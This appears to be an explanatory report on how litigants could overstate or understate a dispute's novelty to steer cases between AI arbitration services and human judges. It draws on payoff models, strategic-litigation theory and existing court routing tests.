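# How Litigants Could Game the Rules That Send Cases from Automated Adjudicators to Human Judges

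## What is an escalation rule, and do any exist yet?

An automated adjudicator is software that decides legal disputes, either by deciding a case itself or by drafting a decision that stands unless a human changes it. Automated adjudication appeals most for small, repetitive disputes, such as unpaid invoices and withheld deposits, where a hearing can cost more than the sum at stake.

Some proposals use a two-tier design, in which software decides routine disputes and a human judge or arbitrator decides the rest. Escalation means moving a case from the software to the human, and the escalation rule determines which cases move. The rule relies on one or more routing criteria, which are features of a case such as its value, subject or novelty. A case is novel if existing law does not clearly settle it, or if its facts differ in a legally relevant way from those of earlier cases. It makes sense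 to keep novel cases for people because software that has learned from past decisions has little to guide it where none of them fits, and someone with authority has to make the new legal rule.

The parties write most of the text that the software sorts, so their choice of words may affect who decides the case.

### One deposit claim, two routes

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and the landlord keeps her whole 900-pound deposit because of a stained carpet. The landlord priced the damage with a phone app that compares photographs from the start and end of the tenancy. The tenant thinks the carpet was already worn out. She fills in an online claim form with the parties' names, the sum, a subject from a drop-down list and a free-text account of what happened, and she uploads the tenancy agreement and her own photographs. The landlord answers in the same way.

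The software checks the fixed fields: two parties, a sum under the ceiling, and "deposit" as the subject. It then classifies the free text or scores how much it differs from past claims. If the claim passes as routine, the software decides the merits. It applies the ordinary rule that a landlord cannot charge a tenant for fair wear and tear, puts the real damage at 250 pounds and orders the landlord to return 650 pounds. Both sides have a decision within days.

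If the claim does not pass, a clerk lists it before a judge, perhaps months later. The judge can ask how old the carpet was, which the form did not ask, and can also rule on whether a landlord may rely on an app's estimate. The tenant may still get 650 pounds, but she has waited longer, both sides have spent more, and other landlords who use the app now have a ruling to take into account.

The claim is a routine dispute about a carpet unless the app matters, in which case it may be a new kind of dispute about automated pricing of damage.

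### What a rule can sort by

Two providers of private arbitration have published rules that illustrate several routing criteria. They are the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit in the United States, and Fortuna Arbitration, a start-up with an automated service called Arbitrus.

- Value: claims below a ceiling stay with the software. The rules that Fortuna Arbitration (2025) wrote for Arbitrus direct any case above 5 million dollars to the Texas Business Courts. That clause sits among provisions on lawsuits about the agreement itself, though, and the fee schedule allows for much larger claims, so it may not be a ceiling on arbitrations.
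- Subject: the software takes one kind of dispute, such as construction contracts, and leaves the rest.
- Documents only: a case stays with the software if nobody needs to hear a witness.
- A party's request: under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides must opt in. If the respondent does not agree, a case that the parties' contract already commits to the Association goes to its ordinary arbitration, and the respondent need not give a reason.
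- Type of ruling: Fortuna Arbitration has a human review any ruling on a motion to withdraw, to dismiss or for summary judgment, all of which can end a case early.
- Low machine confidence: the software attaches a probability to its answer, and cases under some threshold go to a human. Fortuna Arbitration already produces numbers of this sort. It sells parties a forecast before they file, for instance an 80 percent chance of winning, but its rules do not use the forecast to route cases.
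- Novelty score: the software measures how far a case lies from past ones and escalates those that lie furthest away.

The value and subject of the tenant's claim come from the form, and either party can settle consent with a click, but the novelty score comes from the free text.

### How a novelty score works

A novelty score is a number that software assigns to a case for how unlike past cases it is. The usual way to get one is to turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content receive similar lists. One can think of each list as an arrow pointing in some direction. The software compares the arrow for the new case with the arrows for past cases and finds the closest. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for two lists *a* and *b* is

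similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom line corrects for the lengths of the arrows. For lists without negative entries, the result ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (same direction). The novelty score can then be 1 minus the similarity to the nearest past case.

In a simplified example, the list holds only three numbers, which count the sentences in a claim about the deposit, the damage and the pricing app. A past case has the list (5, 4, 0), and a plain version of the tenant's claim has (4, 3, 0). Their similarity is 32 / (5 × 6.40), which is almost exactly 1, so the novelty score is close to 0. If the tenant adds five sentences about the app, her list becomes (4, 3, 5). The similarity falls to 32 / (7.07 × 6.40), or about 0.71, and the novelty score rises to 0.29. With a threshold of 0.2, the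 plain version stays with the software and the longer one goes to a judge, although both concern the same carpet, landlord and 900 pounds.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and no single entry has a meaning as tidy as "sentences about the app". Designers can also average over several near neighbours, or ask a language model directly whether a case raises a new question. Each variant relies on the text, which can be unusual even when the law on it is settled. This is one of several technical weaknesses of such scores.

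Legal software already uses this kind of measure for research. In Law360's *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise*, the founders say that Arbitrus uses cosine similarity to retrieve and rank case law. Using the same calculation to decide which cases go to a human judge would take little engineering, since the software already computes the distances to past cases.

### What exists so far

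The American Arbitration Association has the most fully documented system. It opened its AI arbitrator to two-party, documents-only construction cases on 3 November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). In May 2026, the law firm Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) still described an extension beyond construction as coming later in the year. The association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, now also offers the tool for two-party, documents-only commercial cases.

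The claimant pays 2,500 dollars to bring a case, which is too much for the deposit claim to be worthwhile. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the procedure. Each side files its arguments, evidence and legal authority. The software summarises these, and the parties check the summaries and comment on them. The software then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which the parties never see. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

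It is unclear how much the human arbitrator does. The American Arbitration Association maintains that a human decides every case, and its June 2026 article *The AAA AI Arbitrator* calls that role "central". But the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, and Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, a commentary on the construction-only version, pointed out that the Association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator reviews the submissions and the award. The published rules don't settle whether arbitrators mostly sign what they receive, which would make the tool effectively an automated adjudicator, or work through the file afresh, which would make it closer to a drafting aid.

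Arbitrus is more ambitious. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) presents it as a judge for the private sphere that runs on neural networks and large language models. At its launch in February 2025, the company claimed that it could fully replace human arbitrators, cut the average cost from 100,000 dollars to 10,000 and deliver decisions within 72 hours, according to LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge?* (2025). Under its rules, the software decides and a human agent signs the award. For a consumer claim of up to 75,000 dollars, filing costs 225 dollars and the loser normally pays another 225, so the deposit claim is at least conceivable here.

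A party to an Arbitrus case can appeal to a human arbitrator, but only after the software has ruled and only for certain faults. The possible faults are that the software broke the procedural rules, invented a case or a fact, relied on law irrelevant to the dispute, or cited a source that does not fit the rule it stated. Fortuna Arbitration gives the example of a ruling about a broken vase that rests on a car-crash case and does not explain the analogy. Software with no close precedent may stretch a distant one, so this ground of appeal could let some truly novel cases reach a human by accident. Even then, the human arbitrator cannot reverse the decision on the merits and can at most order a retrial.

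The Canadian firm ADR Chambers (2026) launched a newer service, aiADR, on 4 August 2026 for small-value disputes. The software makes findings of fact and law and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator then reviews the award to confirm that the reasoning is sound. Parties pay a fixed fee and wait less than two months.

None of the three providers names novelty as a ground for escalation. In the American and Canadian services a human sees every award, so there is no second tier. Instead, they sort cases at intake. The American Arbitration Association can also take a case off its platform if the parties agree, if there are more than two parties, or if it finds that the case "does not fit". It could use that last power for a novel case, but its public guidance addresses complexity instead. In October 2025, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answered "Not yet" to the question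 of whether the tool suited complex or subjective cases. But a complex case is not necessarily a novel one. A building dispute with six witnesses and four hundred invoices can rest on settled law. The tenant's question about the pricing app may have no answer yet, even though it is simple to state.

All of these are also private services that parties agree to use. A court that adopted a two-tier design would have to account for litigants who never agreed to it and any legal right they have to a human decision.

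### Two ways to misdescribe a case

Overstating novelty means describing a routine dispute as novel so that it is escalated. If the landlord also had an ordinary repair invoice, the dispute would depend on the age of the carpet. The tenant would be overstating novelty if she then presented it as a test case on automated damage assessment to get a judge.

Understating novelty means describing an unusual dispute as routine so that it stays with the software. For example, a letting company might put a new clause into thousands of tenancy agreements that turns the deposit into a non-refundable membership fee after one late payment. No court has ruled on the clause. When a tenant sues, the company mentions the clause in passing and writes at length about cleaning costs. The company may then get the predictable result it wants, and the clause goes unexamined for another year.

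The law treats some kinds of misdescription differently from others. A tenant who writes that there is no repair invoice, when she has a copy in her inbox, is lying about a fact, which is plainly forbidden. In the English civil courts, a party signs a statement of truth and risks contempt proceedings for knowingly signing a false one. The American Arbitration Association requires parties and their representatives to be honest and may stop administering a case if they break its standards of conduct.

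Choosing which true facts to stress is often lawful. The tenant may give the app five paragraphs and the invoice one line, and every sentence can be accurate. Advocates do this all the time, and it is part of what clients pay them for. It can become improper if an omission misleads, and lawyers in many systems must also tell the court about binding decisions that go against them. Lawyers are already adjusting their emphasis for AI readers. Dechert advises parties to organise submissions "with AI readability in mind", with clear headings and concise position statements, and nothing in that advice is improper.

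The tenant can also choose her legal theory. She might sue for the return of the deposit under the tenancy agreement, or argue that using an app to price damage is an unfair commercial practice. Both may be arguable on the same facts, and a claimant is generally free to plead either, so a rule against false statements does not stop her from choosing the one with fewer precedents.

The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator in March 2026, which lets one party, acting alone, get a non-binding decision produced with the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator. The tool is meant for assessing risk and planning a settlement, but a party could also run two descriptions of the same dispute through it and compare the results.

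There is little direct evidence on whether parties do any of this to steer an automated adjudicator, partly because none of these services has a novelty rule to game, and partly because arbitration is usually confidential, so outsiders would rarely see attempts to game the other criteria. The best available evidence comes from older sorting rules that resemble an escalation rule: the tests courts use to pick out cases of wider importance, England's online portal for minor injury claims, rules that match a case to a court or judge based on what the claimant files, and software that filters text written by people with a stake in the result. In each of them, the sorter relies on a description supplied by someone else. Any inference from them has to allow for their differences from an escalation rule, such as how much harm a wrong decision does and whether an opponent can object.

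## When does it pay to misdescribe a case?

Whether a claimant gains from steering a case towards a human depends on how much better the claimant expects to do there, and on what the switch costs. Suppose the claimant has a routine dispute. A plain account of it has some chance *e* of escalation anyway, because sorting software makes mistakes. If the case is escalated, the claimant pays a fee *F* and wins with chance *h*. If not, the software decides and the claimant wins with chance *m*. With a stake of *S*, the case is worth on average

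value = *m* × *S* + *e* × [(*h* − *m*) × *S* − *F*]

Only the second part depends on *e*. If different wording raises the chance of escalation from *e₀* to *e₁* and costs *c* to produce, misdescribing the case pays when

(*e₁* − *e₀*) × [(*h* − *m*) × *S* − *F*] > *c*

The term in square brackets is the value to the claimant of having a judge decide the case instead of the software. The wording cost *c* includes drafting time, any lawyer's fee and, if the wording is false, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

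### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A claimant seeks 10,000 pounds and has a 0.30 chance of winning before the software and 0.40 before a judge. Going before a judge therefore raises the expected award by 0.10 × 10,000 = 1,000 pounds, or 800 after a 200-pound fee. Rewording the claim to seem novel raises the chance of escalation from 0.05 to 0.45, for an expected gain of 0.40 × 800 = 320 pounds. If the rewording costs 150 pounds, the claimant gains 170 pounds on average.

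If going before the judge carries a 700-pound fee, a hearing is worth only 300 pounds to the claimant. The expected gain from rewording the case is then 120 pounds, so rewording is no longer worthwhile if it costs 150. But if AI drafting cuts that cost to 20 pounds, rewording pays again, and the fee would have to exceed 950 pounds to deter the claimant.

Cheaper wording also makes it worthwhile to misdescribe a case for a smaller increase in the chance of escalation. At the original fee of 200 pounds, a claimant who spends 150 pounds on wording breaks even if it raises that chance by about 19 percentage points. If the wording costs 20 pounds, 2.5 points are enough. With the other numbers as before, the smallest claim worth misdescribing falls from 5,750 pounds to 2,500. The tenant's 900-pound deposit is still too small, since a judge would add only 90 pounds to its expected value and the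 fee is 200. If escalation were free, rewording would gain her 36 pounds before drafting costs, enough to cover a 20-pound draft but not a 150-pound one.

The 700-pound fee also affects people it is not aimed at. An honest litigant with a novel claim worth 2,000 pounds might have a 0.30 chance of winning before the software and a 0.60 chance before a judge. That gain is three times the first claimant's, but it is worth only 600 pounds to her, so she is better off staying with the software. If the system escalates novel claims automatically and charges her the fee, she even has a reason to understate her claim's novelty. Each escalation leaves her 100 pounds worse off, so wording that cuts the chance of escalation by 0.40 saves her 40 pounds on average and costs 20.

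### How much cheaper has wording become?

The fall from 150 pounds to 20 is hypothetical, but drafting costs have clearly dropped. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel puts the average American lawyer's rate at 292 dollars an hour and the cost of common disputes between 2,754 and 6,370 dollars. He expects AI tools to make legal documents much cheaper, which would bring in more abusive claims as well as deserving ones, because the old cost kept out both.

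*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), a study of American federal courts, gives one real price for preparing a filing. In December 2024, a Reddit user posted instructions for immigration applicants who wanted a court to order the government to decide their delayed applications. The user had drafted the petition with a free AI tool and paid a lawyer 150 dollars to review it, about the average rate for half an hour. The post recommended filing in Vermont, which had a small court with a fast docket. Cases filed there by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year before 2022 to 1,121 in the 2024 fiscal year. These applicants had real grievances and were choosing a court rather than misdescribing a case, but the same tools could also produce a petition that misdescribes one.

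The national figures are less dramatic and easier to misread. Kim (2026) reported in the MIT Technology Review article *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* that the share of federal civil lawsuits from self-represented people rose from 11 percent in 2022 to 16.8 percent in 2025, and that the number of filings within those cases more than doubled. Both figures come from Shah and Levy, but the second reflects the total per court rather than the number per case. The study counted docket entries in the first 180 days after filing, including the court's own orders and scheduling notices. By the second quarter of 2025, the total per court from self-represented cases was 158 percent above its earlier average, largely because there were more such cases. Entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3, or 38 percent.

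The increase was concentrated in case types where people often represented themselves even before AI, such as foreclosure and employment disputes. Entries per self-represented case rose by 48 percent in those types but hardly changed in patent, insurance and other types that people usually leave to lawyers. Much of the work proposed for automated adjudicators is closer to the first group.

Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1 percent of those from 2023, and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, which it probably over-represents.

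Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, separately analysed about 2.8 million federal filings and found a similar rise, from 11.33 to 16.94 percent, after the release of ChatGPT. He also looked for AI-like style in civil rights and other statutory complaints that self-represented people had written without a court template, and estimated that about 14 percent of the recent ones had it. Those complaints cited more law than the others, but judges dismissed them more often (61.1 percent against 53.6 percent) and they won no more often.

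Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) disputes that AI explains the surge. It points to rising household debt and to federal agencies that had stopped bringing cases on behalf of the public. It also argues that AI detectors are unreliable and haven't been tested on legal text. The response wrongly treats all 1,600 sampled complaints as the work of self-represented people. Its worry about detectors is partly addressed by the single false alarm among the 800 older complaints, though that result can't show how much AI text the detector misses. The economic objection is stronger, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have identified a causal effect.

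The payoff model can explain the surge without AI, provided that a party can get a new version of its claim with little effort or expense, which is hard to dispute. It is less clear how well rewording a claim works. Cohen-Sasson's flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse. That result may not apply here, because those complaints had to persuade a judge, whereas a reworded claim only has to change how a sorting rule classifies it. None of these studies measured the effect of wording on classification.

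### What the formula leaves out

Delay benefits whoever holds the disputed money. A defendant who owes 10,000 pounds and can earn 8 percent a year on it makes about 600 pounds if escalation to a human judge delays payment by nine months. After a 200-pound escalation fee, the gain is 400 pounds, even if the judge and the software are equally likely to rule in the defendant's favour. Wording that raises the chance of escalation by 40 percentage points is therefore worth 160 pounds, so the defendant would pay 150 pounds for it, unless the court adds interest to the debt.

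Escalation also costs the opponent money, which puts pressure on them to settle. If a hearing would cost the landlord 1,500 pounds in fees and staff time, he is better off raising his offer by any smaller amount than attending. A claimant can profit from this threat without wanting a judge, as long as escalation looks likely enough.

But the opponent can respond. If the landlord points the software to ten near-identical past cases, the chance of escalation in the first example might rise to only 0.20 instead of 0.45. The rewording is then worth 0.15 × 800 = 120 pounds, less than the 150 it costs. The landlord has good reason to do this, since escalation would cost him 1,000 pounds in expectation, plus his own hearing costs. This check is lost if the escalation decision is based only on the claim form. AI also makes the reply cheaper, so both sides may end up writing more. Shah and Levy found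 that docket entries per case rose by 23 percent in represented cases too, and they raise the possibility of an arms race. But their figures compare separate groups of cases, so they don't show one side responding to the other.

Finally, parties act on their own estimates of the odds. Kim describes a plaintiff who slipped in a store and asked for 700,000 dollars, far more than the case was worth, apparently on ChatGPT's advice. Someone who believes that much is at stake will find almost any escalation fee worth paying, so a fee set to deter a well-informed claimant may not deter a badly informed one.

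### Why repeat players calculate differently

The formula ignores any effect a case has on later ones. The legal scholar Marc Galanter explained in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) why that is wrong for some parties. He distinguished one-shotters, who rarely go to court, such as a person injured in a car crash, from repeat players, such as the insurer on the other side. A repeat player has expertise, established relations with court staff and enough cases to risk losing some in order to do better overall. It can also play for rules, which means giving up money in one case to get a better legal rule for the next thousand. To do this, it settles cases likely to set a bad precedent and fights those likely to set a good one.

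The letting company with the untested membership-fee clause shows how large this term can be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has a 0.70 chance of beating a tenant's 900-pound claim before the software and a 0.50 chance before a judge. Wording that cuts the chance of escalation by 0.40 is worth 0.40 × 0.20 × 900 = 72 pounds on that claim. But suppose the clause also earns the company 100,000 pounds a year from other tenants, and a judge's ruling against it would end that income. Each escalation then costs the company an expected 50,000 pounds of one year's income, so the same wording is worth a further 20,000. The tenant has nothing comparable at stake, because the other tenants would benefit from a ruling in her favour but are not paying for her claim.

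If the software learns from the judges' decisions, a litigant who chooses which cases reach a judge also influences what the software learns. Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied a closely related problem in *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*. In their model, a high court decides cases by a fixed rule, and lower courts learn their own rule from the high court's past decisions. A strategic litigator wants the lower courts to follow a third rule and chooses which cases to bring to the high court to achieve this. The litigator knows exactly how the high court will decide and how the lower courts learn. The model assumes that nobody else brings cases in the meantime, and it ignores the money at stake in each case.

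In the simplest version, each case is a point on a line, and lower courts copy the decision in the nearest past case. For the letting company, a case's position could be how many days late the tenant paid. Say human judges would uphold the clause only for payments more than 60 days late. They have ruled for a tenant who was 10 days late and for the company against one who was 90 days late. The software copies the nearer case, so its dividing line is at 50 days. The company arranges for a 62-day case to reach a judge, and wins. The dividing line moves to 36 days, halfway between 10 and 62, and the software starts ruling against tenants who paid 36 to 50 days late, whom a judge would have protected. A 58-day case would undo this, because the tenant would win it and the line would move to 60. The company therefore wants the 62-day case to look novel, so that it goes to a judge, and the 58-day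 case to look routine, so that the software decides it.

No judge made a mistake in that example, and the company may not have lied. Dutz and colleagues also show that a litigator can gain by bringing a case it is certain to lose. For example, lower courts might currently rule for every plaintiff, while the litigator wants nearly all plaintiffs to lose but a few to win. The high court disagrees with the litigator about every case. If the litigator brings one of those few, the high court rules against the plaintiff, and the lower courts copy it and start ruling against every plaintiff, which is most of what the litigator wanted. They find that picking the most useful case at each step can irreversibly damage the litigator's aims, so it helps to plan several cases ahead, which repeat players can do but one-shotters cannot.

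When cases have many features and the lower courts separate wins from losses with a straight boundary, a litigator needs no more than two cases to produce any boundary it can achieve. It can't achieve one that contradicts existing precedents or points too far away from the high court's own view. This result assumes that the litigator can bring any set of facts it likes, but real litigators have to work with the disputes they have. Misdescription may loosen that limit, because a party that controls the text has some control over where the software places the case. This is an inference from the model, which doesn't include misdescription. The model also leaves out competing litigators, who would make the strategy harder in practice.

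### When lawyers keep novel arguments to themselves

Litigants may overstate or understate a case's novelty to manipulate the sorting rule, but lawyers may also drop a novel argument simply because they expect it to fail. *Judges, Creative Lawyers, and Legal Innovation*, a working draft by Shahshahani and Beim (2024), models a lawyer choosing between a conventional and an innovative legal theory. Winning with the innovative theory is worth more, but losing with it does more harm, for instance because it sets a bad precedent. The judge wants to decide correctly but may be biased against the party. Accepting the innovative theory takes her extra effort because she has to justify new law. Effort is less burdensome for a judge with high aptitude.

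In the basic version, the lawyer knows the judge. Let *p* be the strength of the case, from 0.5 for a coin toss to 1 for certainty, and let *k* be the judge's cost of effort, where deciding correctly is worth 1. An unbiased judge accepts a conventional theory whenever the evidence favours the party, but accepts an innovative one only if

*p* ≥ (1 + *k*) / 2

With an effort cost of 0.2, the innovative theory can succeed only in a case with a strength of at least 0.6. With a cost of 0.8, the case needs a strength of at least 0.9, and with a cost of 1 or more, the theory can succeed only in a case that is certain, if at all. The lawyer foresees this and offers the theory only where it will win.

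In the second version, the lawyer knows only what share of judges is able enough to accept an innovative theory. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that a conventional win is worth 1, an innovative win 4 and an innovative loss −2. If the case is strong and no judge is biased, the lawyer tries the innovative theory when

share × 4 + (1 − share) × (−2) ≥ 1

which means that at least half the judges must be able. Below that, even lawyers with strong cases stick to the conventional theory. Shahshahani and Beim find that aptitude matters more than bias here. However biased the judges are, a high enough share of able ones will bring out some innovative theories, but no share of unbiased judges will do so if too few are able.

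An automated adjudicator that only applies settled law is like a judge of very low aptitude. A novel claim's chance of reaching an able judge is the chance of escalation multiplied by the share of able judges. In the first example, the chance of escalation is 0.45, so the result is below one half even if every judge is able. The lawyer therefore pleads the conventional theory, which leaves nothing novel for the software to detect. A reliable route to a judge would help, but making the software more neutral would not.

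The model is a limited guide to two-tier systems. Lawyers can often plead both theories at once, though Shahshahani and Beim argue that the trade-off remains as long as the court might rule on the innovative theory. They also don't solve the version in which cases repeat and the lawyer is unsure of the judge, which is closest to the letting company's position.

In their model, lawyers bring harder theories where they expect able or sympathetic judges, so innovative theories can win more often than conventional ones. A high success rate among escalated cases would therefore not show that an escalation rule had picked the right cases, because it could equally result from lawyers holding back all the novel claims they were unsure of.

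## Do parties game the novelty tests that courts already use?

Several courts already give routine cases a short procedure and novel cases a fuller one, and people who know the law sort them. Four of these courts use written tests that resemble an escalation rule: the US Board of Immigration Appeals, the US federal appeals courts, the European Court of Human Rights and the German regional courts. The US Supreme Court applies a related test when it decides which appeals to hear.

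There appears to be no published study of whether parties describe their cases as novel or routine to change how those cases are routed under the first four tests. Parties may do so undetected, because courts seldom record why they sorted a case as they did, and a skilfully misleading brief looks the same as an honest one. The rules still show what a party could gain from a misleading description and what obstacles it would face. There is more evidence on the Supreme Court.

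### One immigration judge or three

The Board of Immigration Appeals, a 15-member body within the US Department of Justice, hears appeals from the immigration judges who decide whether people may stay in the country. Every appeal goes first to a screening panel, whose members can each decide cases alone. eCFR's *Organization, jurisdiction, and powers of the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) sets out the rule in force in June 2026, which allows a case to go to a three-member panel only in seven circumstances. They include the need to resolve "a complex, novel, unusual, or recurring issue of law or fact", inconsistent rulings by different immigration judges, and the need to reverse the decision under appeal.

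A separate clause for the most routine appeals requires the member to affirm the earlier decision without giving reasons if the result was correct, any errors were harmless, and the issues are "squarely controlled" by precedent and don't require applying it to "a novel factual situation". The same applies if the issues are instead too minor to need a written opinion. The order's fixed wording covers both grounds, so an outsider can't tell which one the member relied on.

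A single member may send a case back or modify the decision, but only a panel may reverse it outright, unless new law plainly requires reversal. However, the need for a reversal is itself a ground for sending a case to a panel, so a member who thinks the immigration judge got an ordinary case wrong can refer it even if it raises nothing novel. Someone with a strong but routine appeal therefore has little reason to overstate its novelty.

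Novelty is more useful to someone with a weak appeal. The Board can summarily dismiss an appeal that has no arguable basis, unless it is supported by a good-faith argument for changing the law. A lawyer may therefore try to rescue a hopeless appeal by presenting it as a challenge to settled law. The risk of discipline is a deterrent, because if the Board summarily dismisses the appeal anyway, it may treat the filing as frivolous behaviour and discipline the lawyer.

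Delay is another possible motive, because the government generally cannot deport someone while an appeal is pending. The Board has 90 days to decide a single-member case and 180 days for a panel case, counted from the completion of the record. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center's *New BIA Procedural Rules* (2026) lists these time limits among the parts of a recent overhaul of the Board's procedures that survived a court challenge. But the extra 90 days for a panel are short compared with the wait in the queue. According to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *All Appeals Filed, Completed, and Pending* (2026), 202,803 appeals were pending at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, and the Board had completed 35,362 that year. At that pace the queue would take more than five years to clear, so a person who wants delay gets most of it just by appealing.

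The queue also gives the Board itself a reason to misclassify cases. Filings almost doubled in the 2025 fiscal year, to 99,603, while completions fell by about a fifth. A member can finish an appeal sooner by treating it as routine. The appellant has little recourse because, under the rule, the sorting standards are internal directives that give nobody a right to a particular form of decision.

The government's table does not show how many appeals went to panels. The number of published precedents gives a rough minimum, because only a panel or the full Board can produce one, apart from the Attorney General's own decisions. An NPR analysis in OPB's *An immigration court few have heard of is quietly shaping policy* (2026) counted 70 published decisions in 2025, the highest yearly total since 2009 and about one for every 500 appeals completed in the fiscal year. Panels also decide cases that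 never become precedents, so their share is higher.

OPB reports that the Board was using these precedents to cement a particular interpretation of the law. A majority of the permanent members, or the Attorney General, decides which panel decisions to publish. The institution can therefore do much of what the strategic litigator does in the model of Dutz and colleagues. It can pick the cases other decision-makers learn from without misdescribing any of them.

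### What the Board reads before it sorts

Board members see much more than the appellant's description. In *Comment from Former Appellate Immigration Judges* (2026), fourteen former members, who together served for about 70 years, said they reviewed the full record and the briefs, with research help from staff attorneys, and caught issues that a busy immigration judge would not have had in mind. They were arguing against a change to the system, so their account is not neutral. But by their account, a screener can find a novel issue that neither the party nor the judge below had labelled as novel.

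The change they opposed would have removed most of that information. The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), an interim rule issued in February, made review on the merits discretionary. The Board would have dismissed every appeal of the main types unless a majority of its permanent members voted to hear it within ten days of filing. The former members objected that appellants would then be able to present arguments only in the notice of appeal, which would be due before they had a transcript of the hearing.

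A federal judge set aside the default dismissals in March, the day before they were to take effect (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations*, 2026). The eCFR still included the text in June. If the provision had survived, the Board would have sorted appeals using a short notice written by one party, much as software sorts claims using an online form.

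The dispute over the rule also exposed a problem in measuring the benefit of fuller review. The Department of Justice claimed that the Board had sustained only 123 of 55,065 appeals between October 2023 and September 2025. The former members found more than 450 sustained appeals among the public decisions from the first 15 months of that period. They suggested that the government had counted a single outcome code, which would leave out many appeals that the Board sustained and then returned to the immigration judge, as well as cases returned to correct an error. A researcher using court records to estimate how much better parties do before a panel would first have to sort out the same codes.

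### Oral argument in the federal appeals courts

In the US federal appeals courts, three judges normally decide an appeal whether or not the lawyers argue it in person. Rule 34(a)(2) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure requires oral argument unless a panel of three judges examines the briefs and record and unanimously agrees that argument is unnecessary. The panel may reach that conclusion if "the dispositive issue or issues have been authoritatively decided", if the appeal is frivolous, or if the briefs and record present the case well enough that argument would not help much.

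Although the rules make a full hearing the default, the courts hear argument in only about a fifth of the appeals they decide on the merits, with large differences between regions. The last of the permitted reasons for refusing argument helps to explain the gap, because it doesn't depend on novelty. A panel can refuse argument on an open question if the briefs cover it well, so an appellant who convinces the judges that the law is unsettled may gain nothing by doing so.

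The rule also lets any party file a statement explaining why the court should or should not allow argument, and some courts require one. The appellant will tend to call the question open and the opponent will tend to call it settled, but the judges can check either claim against the briefs and record.

The word "dispositive" is a useful safeguard because an appellant cannot get a hearing under this test by adding an open question to a case that depends on a settled one. In the deposit dispute, a judge applying the test would disregard the pricing app if a repair invoice proved the cost of the damage, but a novelty score would still count every sentence about the app.

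### Committees in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Most applications are plainly inadmissible, and single judges reject them. Under Article 28 of the Convention, a committee of three judges can decide any of the remaining cases on the merits if the judges are unanimous and the underlying question "is already the subject of well-established case-law of the Court". Other cases normally go to a chamber of seven judges. Committees now deliver most of the Court's judgments.

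The judges and the Court's legal staff work from a standard application form, on which the applicant sets out the facts and the alleged violations, and from copies of the national courts' decisions. If the case gets past the first screening, the state can reply.

Many applicants would prefer the shorter procedure. Someone complaining of an overcrowded prison, an issue on which the Court has ruled many times, wants a quick judgment and has good reason to stress how familiar the complaint is. An applicant whose case has an unusual feature may be tempted to understate its novelty by leaving that feature out. The state may prefer a chamber, either because it thinks the case differs from earlier ones or because the slower procedure suits it.

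Under the Convention, the state may contest the use of the committee procedure but cannot block it. The committee can consider the objection when it decides whether to invite the judge elected for that state to replace one of its members. If an objection were enough to move a case, a government facing hundreds of identical complaints could send every one of them to a chamber.

### Single judges in Germany

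The German test is the closest to an escalation rule in that it applies in a trial court, before any other judge has written an account of the dispute. At the regional courts, which hear the larger civil claims, one judge usually decides alone. Section 348 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires that judge to submit a case to the three-judge chamber if it presents special difficulties of fact or law ("besondere Schwierigkeiten") or has fundamental significance ("grundsätzliche Bedeutung"). The judge has the parties' written pleadings and can question the parties at a hearing.

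The parties can also ask for the chamber, but only jointly. The single judge must then submit the case to the chamber, which hears the parties and takes the case over only if it independently finds special difficulty or fundamental significance. Since one side usually has less to gain from the chamber than the other, the need to agree probably also prevents many tactical requests.

Cases on some subjects, such as banking and medical treatment, start with the full chamber if the court's allocation plan assigns them to it. Section 348a then requires the chamber to pass a case to a single judge if it is neither specially difficult nor fundamentally significant. After that, the single judge can send the case back on his or her own initiative only if a material change in the proceedings has made it specially difficult or fundamentally significant. A party acting alone can't get the case sent back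 by describing the same dispute in more dramatic terms.

The loser also cannot appeal on the ground that the wrong number of judges decided the case, so a dispute over the sorting does not become a second lawsuit. The constitutional right to a lawful judge still limits how freely a court can allocate cases. But the bar on appeals also leaves honest litigants without a remedy when their novel cases wrongly stay with a single judge.

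### Why Supreme Court petitions allege a conflict

The US Supreme Court chooses almost all of its cases. A party who lost in a lower court files a petition for a writ of certiorari, which asks the Court to take the case. According to *Predicting Supreme Court Certiorari Grants* (Feldman, 2025), the Court receives thousands of petitions a year and gives full review to fewer than 100. It grants around 1 percent of petitions overall, and 3 to 5 percent of those from petitioners who pay the filing fee.

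The best-known way to stand out is to show that two appeals courts disagree about federal law, which lawyers call a circuit split. *Which Splits?*, a California Law Review study of the Supreme Court's choices from 1925 to 2022, reports that cases with such conflicts make up about half of the docket, and that researchers consistently identify conflict as the strongest single predictor of review. Oregon State University's *Court Procedures* lists a lower-court conflict among the cues that litigants send to attract the justices' attention.

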